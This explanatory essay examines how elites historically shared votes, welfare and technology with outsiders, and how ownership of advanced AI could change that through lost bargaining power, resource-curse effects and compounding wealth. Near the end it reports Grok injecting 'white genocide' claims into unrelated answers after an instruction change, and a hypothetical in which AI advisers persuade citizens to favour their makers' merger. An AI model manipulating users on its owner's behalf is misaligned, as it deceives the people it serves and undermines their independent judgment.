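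Workers who can always threaten the rich may be less likely to get real political power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party, got a welfare state decades before it became a democracy. Around 1950, South Korea redistributed about half of its farmland and Taiwan about a quarter. Both governments feared communism, but neither country democratised until much later.

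In Britain, riots preceded the reforms of 1832 and 1867. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first, said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". But politicians may exaggerate a danger to win votes for a bill, and an economic slump could cause both riots and reform.

Aidt and Jensen (2011), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, got around the second problem by measuring the threat through revolutions in other countries, which domestic politics could hardly have caused. They studied 12 western European countries between 1820 and 1938. One more revolution elsewhere in Europe roughly doubled the odds of a major voting reform that year. It also raised the share of men with the vote (or of all adults, once women could vote) by just under 2 percentage points. They estimated a long-run effect of about 33 points if the extra threat continued year after year.

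Nearby revolutions did more to widen the vote than distant ones, as one would expect if rulers were judging their own danger. Denmark and the Netherlands both widened the vote after the revolutions of 1848, though neither had a violent revolution. But foreign revolutions might also have led to a wider vote by encouraging reformers at home instead of frightening rulers. Aidt and Jensen call the evidence that a wider vote led to more redistribution mixed, which fits poorly with a theory that the purpose of widening the vote was redistribution.

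Violence may also have had a less direct influence than the theory suggests. Aidt and Franck found that it affected the British election of 1831, which was essential to the success of the 1832 reform. But when members of parliament voted on the bill, they responded to petitions, meetings and demonstrations, not to violence.

### Gains for part of the elite

*Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) argues that most members of an elite might want a wider vote even if nobody threatened them. Suppose a town has 100 voters. Two parties have 40 loyal supporters each, and the other 20 voters are undecided. The winner will have £100 to spend. It could build sewers worth £3 to every resident, or give £5 to each of the 20 undecided voters. Both parties offer the £5, and the 80 loyal voters get nothing.

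Suppose the town extends the vote to 1,000 people, of whom 200 are undecided. The same £100 would give each undecided voter only 50 pence, so both parties promise sewers. The 80 loyal voters are each £3 better off, and they can outvote the 20 who lose their £5.

British public spending fits this story fairly well. Welfare spending fell from 2 percent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 percent for most of the rest of the century. Local governments' share of all public spending rose from 17 percent in 1790 to 41 percent in 1890, largely because they built sewers, water systems and paved roads. Rich voters gained too, because cholera spread from poor districts to wealthy ones. Lizzeri and Persico don't deny that fear of revolution helped the reformers, and acknowledge that direct taxes rose substantially after 1870.

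Basu and colleagues think the sewers were a result of reform rather than its purpose. They used 300 parliamentary votes between 1830 and 1918 to estimate what share of men each MP wanted to let vote. From the 1840s to the 1910s, the share Liberals wanted was more than 50 percentage points higher than the share comparable Conservatives wanted. MPs from highly unequal constituencies wanted a share 10 to 20 points lower than MPs from highly equal ones, probably because poor voters in unequal constituencies would have demanded higher taxes.

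Their results make it hard to treat the elite as a group united by one fear. But party advantage can't fully explain the reforms either. The Conservatives passed the 1867 reform and lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that the reform added far more voters in the towns than in the countryside, where the party was strong. Many Conservatives accepted votes for all men only during the First World War, when excluding men the country needed as soldiers had become more damaging.

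### Newly rich outsiders

Some of the people who demanded the vote were already rich. Manchester was the centre of the cotton industry but had no MP of its own before 1832. A hostile government could tax or seize a manufacturer's factory, while a labourer had little for it to take. Ansell and Samuels argue in *Inequality and Democratization* that rising groups like the manufacturers demand a say in government to protect what they have gained.

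Inequality may be a sign of pressure for democracy. In *Inequality and Democratization*, Ansell and Samuels explain that incomes become more unequal when a middle class and an industrial working class pull ahead of a poor majority, even if the very rich gain nothing. They found that countries with unequal incomes were more likely to democratise, while countries where a few families owned most of the land were less likely to.

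This seems to contradict the British finding that MPs from unequal places opposed giving more people the vote. Both could be true, since rising groups may demand reform most strongly where sitting politicians fear it most. But newly rich people mainly want protection for themselves. The 1832 reform gave Manchester two MPs but still left more than 80 percent of British men without a vote.

### When rulers block a technology

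Rulers also decide whether to allow new technology. They have a reason to welcome it because they can usually tax the wealth it creates, but it may also help people who could replace them to get rich or organise. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) conclude that rulers are most likely to block a technology when they face some political competition but not much.

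The table illustrates the reasoning with invented numbers. Power is worth 100 to a ruler without the technology and 120 with it, because the technology creates more to tax. The last two columns show these values multiplied by the ruler's chance of staying in power.

| Ruler's position | Chance of staying if the ruler blocks it | Chance of staying if the ruler allows it | Expected value of blocking | Expected value of allowing |
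|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 99% | 97% | 99 | 116 |
| Somewhat threatened | 80% | 50% | 80 | 60 |
| Strongly contested | 20% | 40% | 20 | 48 |

A secure ruler can allow the technology because it hardly helps challengers. A ruler who faces strong competition has to allow it, because the public would otherwise turn to a rival who promised to. A ruler between these extremes is strong enough to block the technology and has good reason to fear it.

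Acemoglu and Robinson (2002) apply this to the nineteenth century in an earlier version of the paper. Britain, Germany and the United States industrialised, while landed aristocrats in Russia and Austria-Hungary held industry back. American politicians faced strong competition, and British and German aristocrats were fairly confident of keeping their positions. But Emperor Francis I of Austria resisted railways because he feared they would bring revolution.

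A foreign threat can lead rulers to allow technology they would otherwise block, because blocking it may lose them a war. Russia built few railways before its defeat in the Crimean War in 1856 and many more afterwards. But five countries are too few to test the theory, and knowing which aristocracies survived can bias judgments about which were secure.

If the theory is right, a little competition can be worse for outsiders than none. A government that could still suppress its opponents, but feared what they might do with AI, would have the strongest reason to restrict it. A secure elite might let everyone have a nanofactory, particularly a locked one that couldn't make weapons, because outsiders would have no chance of using it to gain power.

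### How many supporters a leader needs

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The theory explains a leader's generosity by the number of supporters the leader needs to stay in power. They call these supporters the winning coalition, and the larger group of people who could belong to it the selectorate.

Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend. If the leader divides it among 1,000 essential supporters, each gets $1 million, and no water system is worth that much to them. If the leader divides it among 10 million supporters, each gets $100, so they would prefer that the leader spend the money on a water system worth $300 to each of them. People outside the coalition can then drink the water too.

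A leader can keep a small coalition loyal for less money when the selectorate, the pool of people who could join the coalition, is large. Suppose a leader needs 1,000 supporters and could choose them from a million people. A supporter who helps a rival take over then has about a one in 1,000 chance of joining the rival's coalition. Supporters therefore accept less to stay loyal, and the leader can keep more of the money.

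Bueno de Mesquita's favourite example is Leopold II. As king of Belgium, Leopold had to work with a parliament and a growing electorate, and the country got labour laws and better schools. In the Congo, which he held as private property from 1885 to 1908, he needed little more than an armed force, and his agents used forced labour and terror to collect rubber. But racism could explain much of the difference. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) also reanalysed the statistical evidence and found that many of the theory's main results disappeared once they controlled properly for democracy.

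If machines could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, a leader would need fewer supporters. The theory predicts that the leader would then spend more on those few and less on everyone else.

### How privileges become rights

In *Violence and Social Orders*, North, Wallis and Weingast (2009) describe a limited access order, in which powerful people could fight one another but keep the peace because each has a valuable privilege, such as a trading monopoly, that a war would destroy. These elites keep outsiders from having the same privileges, which would be worth less if everyone had them. In an open access order, anyone who meets the same conditions can start a company or a political party.

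The change starts within the elite. A merchant whose monopoly depends on the king's favour may lose it when another faction gains influence, so the merchant is safer if such rights depend on a general rule that the king applies to everyone in the elite. Once that rule exists, it is fairly easy to extend to outsiders, and a faction that needs their investment or support may extend it. Before 1844, most English businesses needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament to incorporate. After that, they could incorporate by registering.

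North and his colleagues think three things must be in place before elites share power with everyone else: laws that bind the elite, organisations that outlive their members, and political control of the armed forces. They base this mainly on Britain, France and the United States, and the theory describes those countries better than it predicts which others will follow.

A very small elite may be slower to share power and technology with everyone else. Ten AI owners could protect their privileges through personal deals, but ten thousand would find that difficult and would probably need general rules, which they could later extend to other people.

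### What outsiders have to offer

These theories disagree about motives, but in all of them a faction brings in outsiders who can offer something it needs, such as votes, soldiers, taxes or labour, or who can cause unrest it wants to avoid. Taxes matter most in what *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* calls collective-action theories, in which an elite widens the vote because it can't pay for a valuable public project by itself.

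Rivalry has spread technology for similar reasons. In 1953 President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, which reversed much of the secrecy that Congress had imposed in 1946. The United States and the Soviet Union then competed for allies by helping dozens of countries build research reactors. Both withheld their bomb designs, but India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium made in a Canadian-supplied reactor with American heavy water.

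Outsiders can lose their gains once the faction that helped them no longer needs their support. About 180,000 Black soldiers served in the Union army during the American Civil War. In 1870 the victorious Republicans, who wanted Black votes in the South, amended the constitution to forbid states from denying anyone the vote because of race. By the late 1890s the party could win national elections without those votes, and it did little to stop southern states from using poll taxes and literacy tests to exclude Black voters. In Louisiana the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,000 in 1900.

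This is a problem for Acemoglu and Robinson's model, which assumes that an elite can't take the vote back. Their own historical account includes another exception, in which France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848 but took it from 2.8 million of them in 1850. Giving people the vote is a credible promise only if they, or allies who need them, can defend it.

### If AI could supply these things

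The table gives guesses about what would happen to outsiders' bargaining power if AI and robots could do nearly all human work.

| What outsiders offer | What could replace it | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | AI and robots | Work that people want a human to do |
| Soldiers | Drones and robots | Human commanders, if the law requires them |
| Taxes | Taxes on a few AI companies | Taxes on outsiders' land |
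| Calm | Automated surveillance and police | Sabotage, if machines can't prevent it |
| Votes | Nothing, while elections decide who governs | A reason for parties to court outsiders |

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that such machines would end owners' and workers' dependence on each other. Elites would then have a reason to undo reforms such as public education, because a country's production and military strength would no longer depend on its people. He presents this as an unlikely extreme.

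Foreign threats might no longer help outsiders either. In the nineteenth century, a government that feared invasion needed healthy recruits and skilled workers as well as railways. A government that could fight with machines would do better to spend its money on chips than on its people's health and skills.

Ordinary people's votes would give them leverage for longer than their labour would, because a faction that wanted to win elections would still have to please voters. But removing a government that loses and refuses to leave currently depends on soldiers, police and officials who could disobey it, and AI might replace them as well.

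Shared dangers give elites a weaker reason to include outsiders, but one that doesn't depend on outsiders being useful. Victorian voters paid for sewers partly because they could catch cholera from people who had no vote. An AI-rich elite that lived near outsiders would still have a reason to prevent epidemics among them. But it could do so by providing clean water without sharing power, and it wouldn't need to provide even the water if it had good enough medicine or lived far enough away.

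Outsiders would therefore be wise to bargain early. In the revolution example, a promise of future payments loses value as q falls, and the elite no longer has to pay once q reaches zero. While people can still strike, vote and refuse orders, they could demand something permanent, such as a share of control over the machines. They would also need someone to enforce the agreement later, perhaps a rival company or a foreign government with its own reasons to do so.

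### When one faction destroys the others

A divided elite doesn't always look for allies among outsiders. The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups by insiders removed about two-thirds of them. Popular uprisings removed about a tenth, and another tenth stepped down under public pressure to democratise. The immediate result was usually that one insider replaced another. Some coups later led to elections, so these figures understate how often a split eventually helped outsiders.

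A faction can also win completely. In the summer of 1924, seven men belonged to the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee. By the end of August 1940, only Stalin was still alive. He had allied with some colleagues against others and then turned on his allies. Ordinary citizens gained no power from any of these splits, and hundreds of thousands of them died in the purges.

Outsiders may help one side win and still gain little power. In the last century of the Roman Republic, rival generals recruited poor citizens with promises of land. Many of the soldiers got land, but the civil wars ended with Augustus in sole command of the army, and elections no longer decided who ruled.

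Sharing power was safer for British politicians because losing an election did not ruin them. Benjamin Disraeli steered the 1867 reform through the House of Commons and lost the 1868 election, but he kept his life and property and became prime minister again in 1874. A faction that expects prison or death if it loses has much less reason to let outsiders choose the winner.

### Would very rich factions still fight?

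Some people expect such fights to become rarer if AI makes every faction extremely rich, because a faction that has almost everything it wants gains little from taking more. This is plausible for factions that care mainly about wealth.

Suppose a faction values each doubling of its wealth equally. The winner of a fight doubles its wealth, and the loser is left with the bare minimum to live on. A faction with 100 times that minimum would risk about 6.6 doublings to gain one, so it should fight only if its chance of winning is at least 87 percent. A faction with a million times the minimum would risk about 20 doublings and would need a chance of at least 95 percent.

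But a faction may also fight because it fears its rivals. The table shows how likely a faction must be to win for attacking first to make sense, given the chance that a rival will otherwise attack and defeat it.

| Chance that a rival attacks and wins | Faction with 100 times the minimum | Faction with a million times the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87% | 95% |
| 10% | 78% | 86% |
| 50% | 43% | 48% |

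Greater wealth makes a faction more cautious in every row of the table, but fear of attack matters far more. If a rival's attack has a 50 percent chance of succeeding, even the richer faction should strike first when its own odds of success are slightly worse than even. AI could increase this fear if one owner might gain a decisive lead in secret. Some factions also want things that more wealth can't give all of them, such as the highest rank or the power to impose a religion.

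A lasting peace between rich factions would spare outsiders a war, but it could also leave those outsiders with less influence. Factions that no longer fear one another need allies less, so they have less reason to offer anyone else votes or technology.

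## Would owners provide for people who have nothing to trade?

In the past, elites shared votes and public services partly because they needed outsiders as workers, taxpayers or soldiers. If AI and robots did every kind of work more cheaply than people can, outsiders without property would have nothing to sell, and owners would have no commercial reason to serve them. The outsiders would depend on one another and on whatever the owners gave away.

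### Ten thousand owners

The essay *The benevolence of the butcher* takes its title from Adam Smith, who wrote that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest and not to his kindness. It argues that AI could end this arrangement:

1. Until now, machines have multiplied what a worker can produce. Factory owners still needed people to run the machines and to buy the products.
2. AI that can do every job, combined with capable robots, replaces workers instead of making them more productive.
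3. About 10,000 people own this AI and the hardware it runs on, and nobody else can use it.
4. The owners can get what they want by trading with one another the goods that their machines make.
5. Outsiders can't force them to share. Strikers can't withhold labour that nobody wants, and robot soldiers won't change sides out of sympathy with a revolt.
6. Everyone else therefore gets only what the owners choose to give.

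The claim that nobody else can use the AI is hard to defend, because outsiders have so far matched the best models within months, and any of the 10,000 could publish a model's weights. The claim about revolts assumes that robots obey their owners completely. If the robots might refuse to shoot, or might obey a court instead, their owner would still have to bargain. The essay discusses banning capable robots so that owners would still need people to farm and mine, but says a society that had failed to stop the AI probably wouldn't stop the robots.

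People who have nothing to offer the owners would not necessarily be destitute. If the owners traded only with one another, their machines couldn't take outsiders' jobs, because no outside employer could hire a machine. The other eight billion people could go on growing food and treating patients for one another, as they do now.

Outsiders would become destitute if they also lost the land, mines and power stations that their own economy needs. The owners of AI might already hold these or buy them up, so in this scenario ownership of land and energy matters as much as ownership of AI. Outsiders could also lose their wages if the owners sold robot labour to some of them. If a robot picks fruit for $1 an hour, a farmer won't pay a neighbour $3 an hour to do it, even if both are outsiders. The farmer gains, but the neighbour loses their only source of income.

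### AI revenue as oil revenue

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply a similar argument to governments. A government that taxes its people's work collects more when they are healthy, educated and free to start businesses, so it has a reason to build schools. A government funded by oil has less reason to, since better schools don't increase oil revenue. Drago and Laine expect AI revenue to weaken governments' and companies' incentive to invest in people in the same way.

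Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies grew to a similar share elsewhere, they would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

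Some writers think AI wealth could give rulers even less reason to provide for their people than oil wealth does. Rulers who expect their oil to run out have a reason to develop other industries, but AI doesn't run out. An oil state also needs engineers, officials and soldiers, whom AI could replace. A country that taxed its AI companies to support its people might fall behind a rival that spent the money on more AI.

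According to *The Intelligence Curse*, owners could keep their machines busy with projects of their own, such as colonising Mars or making themselves secure, and sell land, energy and computing power to one another. Such an economy could grow very large while producing hardly anything for outsiders. Companies' need for customers, a common reason for expecting owners to provide for everyone, may therefore not help people who have nothing to trade.

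### What oil has done to governments

The evidence on oil partly supports this comparison. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2014) reviewed hundreds of studies and concluded that oil helps dictatorships survive. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. A statistical summary of 29 studies found that oil had a negative effect on democracy.

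The usual explanation is that a ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, and that people who pay little tax demand less from their government. Ross describes a field experiment with 1,863 Indonesian villagers in which simulated taxation led people to monitor their officials more, but a simulated windfall did not.

Oil's effect on democracies is much less clear. Some studies find that oil makes them more stable, while others find no effect, or harm only where institutions are weak. This matters for AI because many leading developers are in the United States. The oil evidence gives more reason to expect AI revenue to prolong a dictatorship than to destroy an established democracy.

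Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this idea in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that oil countries may have lasting features, such as their history, that make them less democratic than other countries with or without oil. They therefore followed each country over time, using data from as early as 1800, and found that resource wealth did not generally hold back democracy.

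Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was right about a different period. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms. After 1980, countries below the $100 threshold became democratic at more than twice the rate of those above it. With a threshold of $500, the rate was five times as high for countries below it.

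So oil helped dictators only once they collected the money themselves. Private companies now collect most AI revenue and governments get a share through taxes, which is closer to the oil industry before the 1970s. The comparison with oil would fit better if a government took over its AI companies, or if an AI company became powerful enough to act as a government.

Even the later curse may be mostly regional. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* attributes it overwhelmingly to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula and suggests that oil may have modestly helped democracy elsewhere. Oil producers in Latin America, for example, became democratic. Most published studies are consistent with a curse, but Ross's *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2018) notes considerable disagreement about how it works, which makes it hard to say whether AI would have the same effect.

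### Generous and stingy dictators

Dictators with similar oil wealth have treated their people very differently. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and both later received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the money, it fell only from 263 to 109.

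Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of revolution. Oman's rulers faced an organised movement that wanted to overthrow them, so they used schools and clinics to reduce support for it. Across the world, oil-rich countries that faced such a movement had secondary school enrolment about 15 percentage points higher over the following 15 years than oil-rich countries that didn't. Threats from separatists, who wanted their own state, had no similar effect.

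AI might remove this motive. Drago and Laine expect rulers with advanced AI to detect nearly every serious threat and to have drones that could defeat an uprising. They also warn that a ruler who gives in to a threat can return to repression later. Eibl and Hertog are more hopeful about welfare that already exists, since cutting it gives opponents something to unite around. But this protects welfare only if the ruler still fears opponents.

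### Why rich countries support people who don't work

The best evidence that owners might provide for people with nothing to trade is that rich countries already support many people whose work has little market value. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) gives the destitute, the disabled and the elderly as examples. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that could do people's jobs.) OECD countries spend about a fifth of national income on public social programmes, and the largest part goes to pensions.

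However, this spending is partly insurance. Taxpayers expect to grow old, and almost any of them could become disabled. Pensioners also vote, and most once paid taxes. An owner with a trillion dollars has less need for insurance against poverty, although one who feared losing everything to a rival might still want a safety net.

Democratic governments could continue these payments if they kept control over the owners. The essay *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* suggests that voters might even become more willing to tax wealth. Many voters now accept large fortunes because they think a growing economy needs them, but they might feel differently about immortal owners who did no work.

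### A bargain among the owners

Trammell and Ho explain why rich people might keep paying taxes even if each would rather not. When one of them evades tax, the others in effect act against the evader, because their taxes fund the courts and inspectors. Each keeps paying because the same system would punish anyone who stopped.

In theory, owners could provide for people who have nothing to trade even without a government. Trammell and Ho describe a "philanthropic equilibrium", in which owners value one another's cooperation and cooperate only with those who give to these outsiders. Suppose the others' cooperation is worth $10 billion a year to each owner, and the custom is to give $1 billion a year. An owner who doesn't give saves $1 billion this year but loses $10 billion in trade every year from then on. Everyone therefore gives, even if nobody cares about outsiders.

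If V is the yearly value of cooperation and δ is the discount factor, as in the cartel example, the threat can sustain any yearly gift T up to δV. With V at $10 billion and δ at 0.9, the limit is $9 billion. But the same threat could also sustain a gift of zero, or a custom in which each owner spends $1 billion on statues. The theory shows that generosity could last once it became the custom, but it gives no reason to expect that custom rather than another.

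A shock could end this arrangement. If a financial crash left one owner unable to give, the others might keep trading with that owner because refusing would cost them money. Another owner might then claim to be short of cash the next year. Once the owners stopped expecting punishment for not giving, none would have a selfish reason to give. They could also agree to keep trading and drop the gifts, which would leave each of them $1 billion a year better off. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on such an arrangement.

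A legal right to payments is safer, particularly if the recipients can vote, but politicians can still cut the payments. Since 1982 Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend. Alaskans still had votes, courts and jobs, which outsiders in the 10,000-owner scenario might lack.

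### What would generosity cost?

If the economy grew enough, even very selfish owners could support everyone at little cost to themselves. World output in 2024 was about $111 trillion, or roughly $13,700 for each of about 8.1 billion people. If the economy were 100 times larger, 1% of its output would equal all of 2024's output. Shared equally among the same number of people, that 1% would give a family of four about $55,000 a year.

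The table shows the yearly payment per person for other sizes of economy and other degrees of generosity, at today's population and prices.

| Size of the economy | Owners give 0.1% | Owners give 1% | Owners give 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | $14 | $137 | $1,370 |
| 10 times larger | $137 | $1,370 | $13,700 |
| 100 times larger | $1,370 | $13,700 | $137,000 |

A few generous owners could feed people who have nothing to trade, provided that the other owners didn't interfere. In the economy that is 100 times larger, if people with 8 percent of the owners' wealth gave 1 percent of their income, everyone could have about $1,100 a year, roughly the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day. By contrast, owners can keep a technology from outsiders only if all of them cooperate.

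Providing for everyone would be harder before the economy grows that large. At 3 percent growth a year, it would take 156 years to become 100 times larger, and even at 30 percent it would take more than 17. If people lost their jobs while output was still close to today's level, paying everyone $1,100 a year would cost about 8 percent of output. Rich countries could afford that, but the gift would no longer be trivial.

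Prices could also change. Machines might make clothes and medicine much cheaper, so $13,700 would buy more than it does now. But if owners wanted farmland for data centres and solar panels, rent and food could become more expensive. In that case, a promise of enough food and housing would protect people better than a fixed sum.

### Owners who always want more

An owner with unlimited aims may be unwilling to give away even a small share of their wealth. Someone who wants a comfortable life won't notice the loss of 1 percent, but someone who wants to settle as many planets as possible will settle 1 percent fewer. The sacrifice is still small, because if an owner's wealth doubles every year, giving away 1 percent of it sets them back by about five days.

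*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* points out that the galaxy has about 400 billion stars, more than 100 million for each of the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires. An owner who wanted more could leave the Earth to everyone else and give up almost nothing in the long run. Early on, though, the owners would need the Earth's land, metals and energy to build their first spacecraft, and this is also when they could most easily push everyone else aside.

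Owners who give away wealth fall behind competitors who don't. If two owners start with equal wealth and one gives away 1 percent of its wealth every year, after a century it will have only about 37 percent as much as the other. An owner who feared its rivals might stop giving for that reason alone. A tax that every owner had to pay would solve this problem by leaving their relative positions unchanged, so generous owners might want a government to impose one.

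Owners who want to be superior to other people wouldn't necessarily refuse to provide for them. If 10,000 owners shared an economy 100 times larger than today's and gave away 1 percent of their income, each would still have about $1.1 trillion a year, or 80 million times what each outsider received. Giving outsiders enough to eat wouldn't threaten the owners' rank. But an owner who enjoyed having servants, or being begged for help, would lose something if nobody needed the money.

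### Foreigners and future children

Owners might be generous only to their own country. Sam Altman has proposed a fund, financed by taxes on companies and land, that would pay a dividend to every adult American. *The benevolence of the butcher* asks what would happen to people elsewhere if American companies also captured most of the value of their jobs. About 96 percent of the world's people live outside the United States, and their governments couldn't easily tax a company with no staff or property in their countries.

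Foreign aid is a useful guide, because its recipients can't vote in the countries that pay for it. In 2024 the main donor countries gave 0.33 percent of their national income, less than half the United Nations' target of 0.7 percent. If owners gave outsiders 0.33 percent of an economy 100 times larger than today's, each outsider would receive about $4,500 a year. That would transform the lives of the world's poorest people but leave most people in rich countries far worse off than they are now. Governments give aid partly to win allies and trade, and owners who needed neither might give less.

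Population growth could make each person's share of even a large gift small. If the fund stopped growing while the population grew by 2 percent a year, the payment per person would halve in 35 years. This is the weakest of the objections for now, because birth rates are falling in most countries and the United Nations expects the world population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the 2080s. With that many people, one percent of the larger economy would give each person about $10,800 instead of $13,700.

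The problem could return with new technology. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* considers a future in which artificial wombs and robot nannies let one person have thousands or even millions of children, and concludes that somebody would have to limit how many children could receive a basic income. Whoever set that limit would have power over other people's families as well as their income.

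### How people treat animals

Animals are the most troubling comparison, since people have long held almost complete power over them and often withhold help that would cost very little. Letting a hen out of a cage adds a few cents to the cost of each egg, but in 2025 more than half of American laying hens were still in cages. Many people say they care about animals, and some give up meat for that reason, yet people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year.

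But farm animals suffer partly because people want something from them, while owners in this scenario would want nothing from outsiders. Horses may be a closer comparison. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960 as tractors replaced them. Farmers had fed them because they were useful, and bred far fewer once they weren't.

People's treatment of wild animals has been more mixed. People have destroyed much of their habitat, usually because they wanted the land, not because they wished the animals harm. But governments have also protected about 17 percent of the world's land, at least on paper, much more than the 1 percent in the calculation above. If owners behaved similarly, outsiders might be fairly safe wherever they weren't in the way.

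Owners would probably treat outsiders better than animals, because outsiders can explain what they need and organise to demand it. Some outsiders would also be the owners' friends and relatives, who have friends and relatives of their own. These ties might weaken over generations if owners lived apart from everyone else, so they give more reason for confidence about the first few decades than about the following centuries.

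### Goods without the technology

An owner could feed, house and cure everybody without letting outsiders use the technology that makes this possible. Oman's rulers did something similar when they expanded schools and clinics but kept control over policy. Owners of advanced AI might give away a medicine but refuse to share the AI that designed it, for safety or to keep their lead.

The difference matters most if the owner changes its mind. People who receive food parcels go hungry when the parcels stop. People with an unlocked nanofactory, or with a capable AI model and enough hardware to run it, could continue without the owner's help. Free hosted access to AI is closer to the parcels, because the owner can end it at any time. (Proposals to give citizens a share of the capital itself, or a right to switch it off, try to reduce this dependence.)

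An owner's kindness is a poor guide to whether outsiders would get the technology, and a selfish owner may have more reason to share it than a generous one. A selfish owner who felt obliged to help but disliked the yearly cost could give outsiders an older AI model and some robots so that they could support themselves. A kind owner who worried about accidents might prefer to send finished goods indefinitely. Even if the technology were shared, it would be of little use to people who had no land or energy to run it.

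## Does private control entrench power even where access is broad?

Owners of advanced AI can become hard to remove from power even if they sell their best systems to everyone. Customers may come to depend on a service that the owner can alter or withdraw, while the owner's wealth grows faster than other people's. Whoever controls the AI may no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials. Institutions could also stop serving people's interests without anyone planning it.

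### Dependence on a hosted service

Customers become dependent in stages. A hospital might at first use a hosted AI model for letters and appointments, and could easily stop. Then it connects the model to its patient records and stops training staff to do the work by hand. If switching providers would now cost $1 million and the hospital plans five years ahead, its provider can charge up to about $200,000 a year more than an equally good competitor without giving the hospital a financial reason to leave. The switching cost also lets the provider impose some rules the hospital dislikes.

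Providers sometimes cut customers off. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, less than a week's notice that it would lose most of its direct access to Claude. OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The next month, Microsoft suspended email and other services at Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, after the European Union sanctioned the company. Nayara complained that it couldn't reach its own data, sued in Delhi, and had the services back within about a week.

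Both companies survived. Windsurf could offer other developers' models, and Nayara could take its complaint to court. A customer with neither option would be in much more danger. Governments can also use this dependence, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when its order led Anthropic to cut off every user of Fable 5.

An owner can also change what a service tells people. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed because the change was clumsy. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, two AI companies want to merge, and citizens ask their personal AI advisers whether they should. The same two companies make the advisers, which argue persuasively for the merger. Everyone in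 the scenario has access to AI, and the companies influence them through it.

The legal scholar Cohen (2025) attributes the power of technology "oligarchs" partly to this kind of dependence. Their companies provide infrastructure, so millions of people can't avoid the consequences of their decisions. She also points to company law, which founders have used to keep personal control as their firms grow.

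Open-weight models limit how far an owner can exploit customers who depend on its model. A hospital that can fall back on a downloaded model loses only the difference in quality, plus the cost of switching. This protection weakens if the quality gap between open and closed models widens, or if the hospital can't rent chips to run the downloaded model.

### Compounding wealth

Even if every customer is satisfied, a company's owners may slowly come to hold a large part of the world's wealth. If their wealth grows by 12 percent a year and total wealth by 10 percent, then after t years their share is (1.12/1.10)ᵗ times what it was at the start. It doubles in ln 2/ln(1.12/1.10), or about 38 years. A group with 5 percent of everything would have 10 percent after 38 years and 20 percent after 77. (The gap would have to close eventually, since nobody can own more than everything.)

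The doubling time depends mainly on the gap between the two growth rates and hardly at all on the overall growth rate. At 5 percent against 3 percent, the share doubles in 36 years. At 20 percent against 10 percent, it doubles in eight years.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel explain why AI might open such a gap and keep it open. They argue that capital accumulation has so far corrected itself. A firm with more machines than its workers can use gains little from buying another, so as the rich save more, returns fall and wages rise because workers become the scarce input. If robots could do all the work, this correction would end, and nearly all income would go to the machines' owners. Ownership is already very unequal. The richest 1 percent of American households hold 54 percent of publicly traded shares, and the poorer half hold 1 percent.

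The richest owners' wealth would also grow faster than that of other owners. Rich people tend to save a larger part of their income, and they can invest in fast-growing private companies that small savers can't reach. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Anthropic's stock offering is a partial counterexample, because anyone with a brokerage account can now buy a share. But its early investors had already collected the gains from its fastest growth.

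New fortunes have usually overtaken old ones. Robert Arnott, William Bernstein and Lillian Wu found that only 34 of the 400 richest Americans on *Forbes*'s 1982 list were still on the list in 2014, though some of the others had dropped off because they died. Trammell and Patel expect less of this turnover if AI systems start the new companies, because people who are already wealthy could own those systems and leave them to their children.

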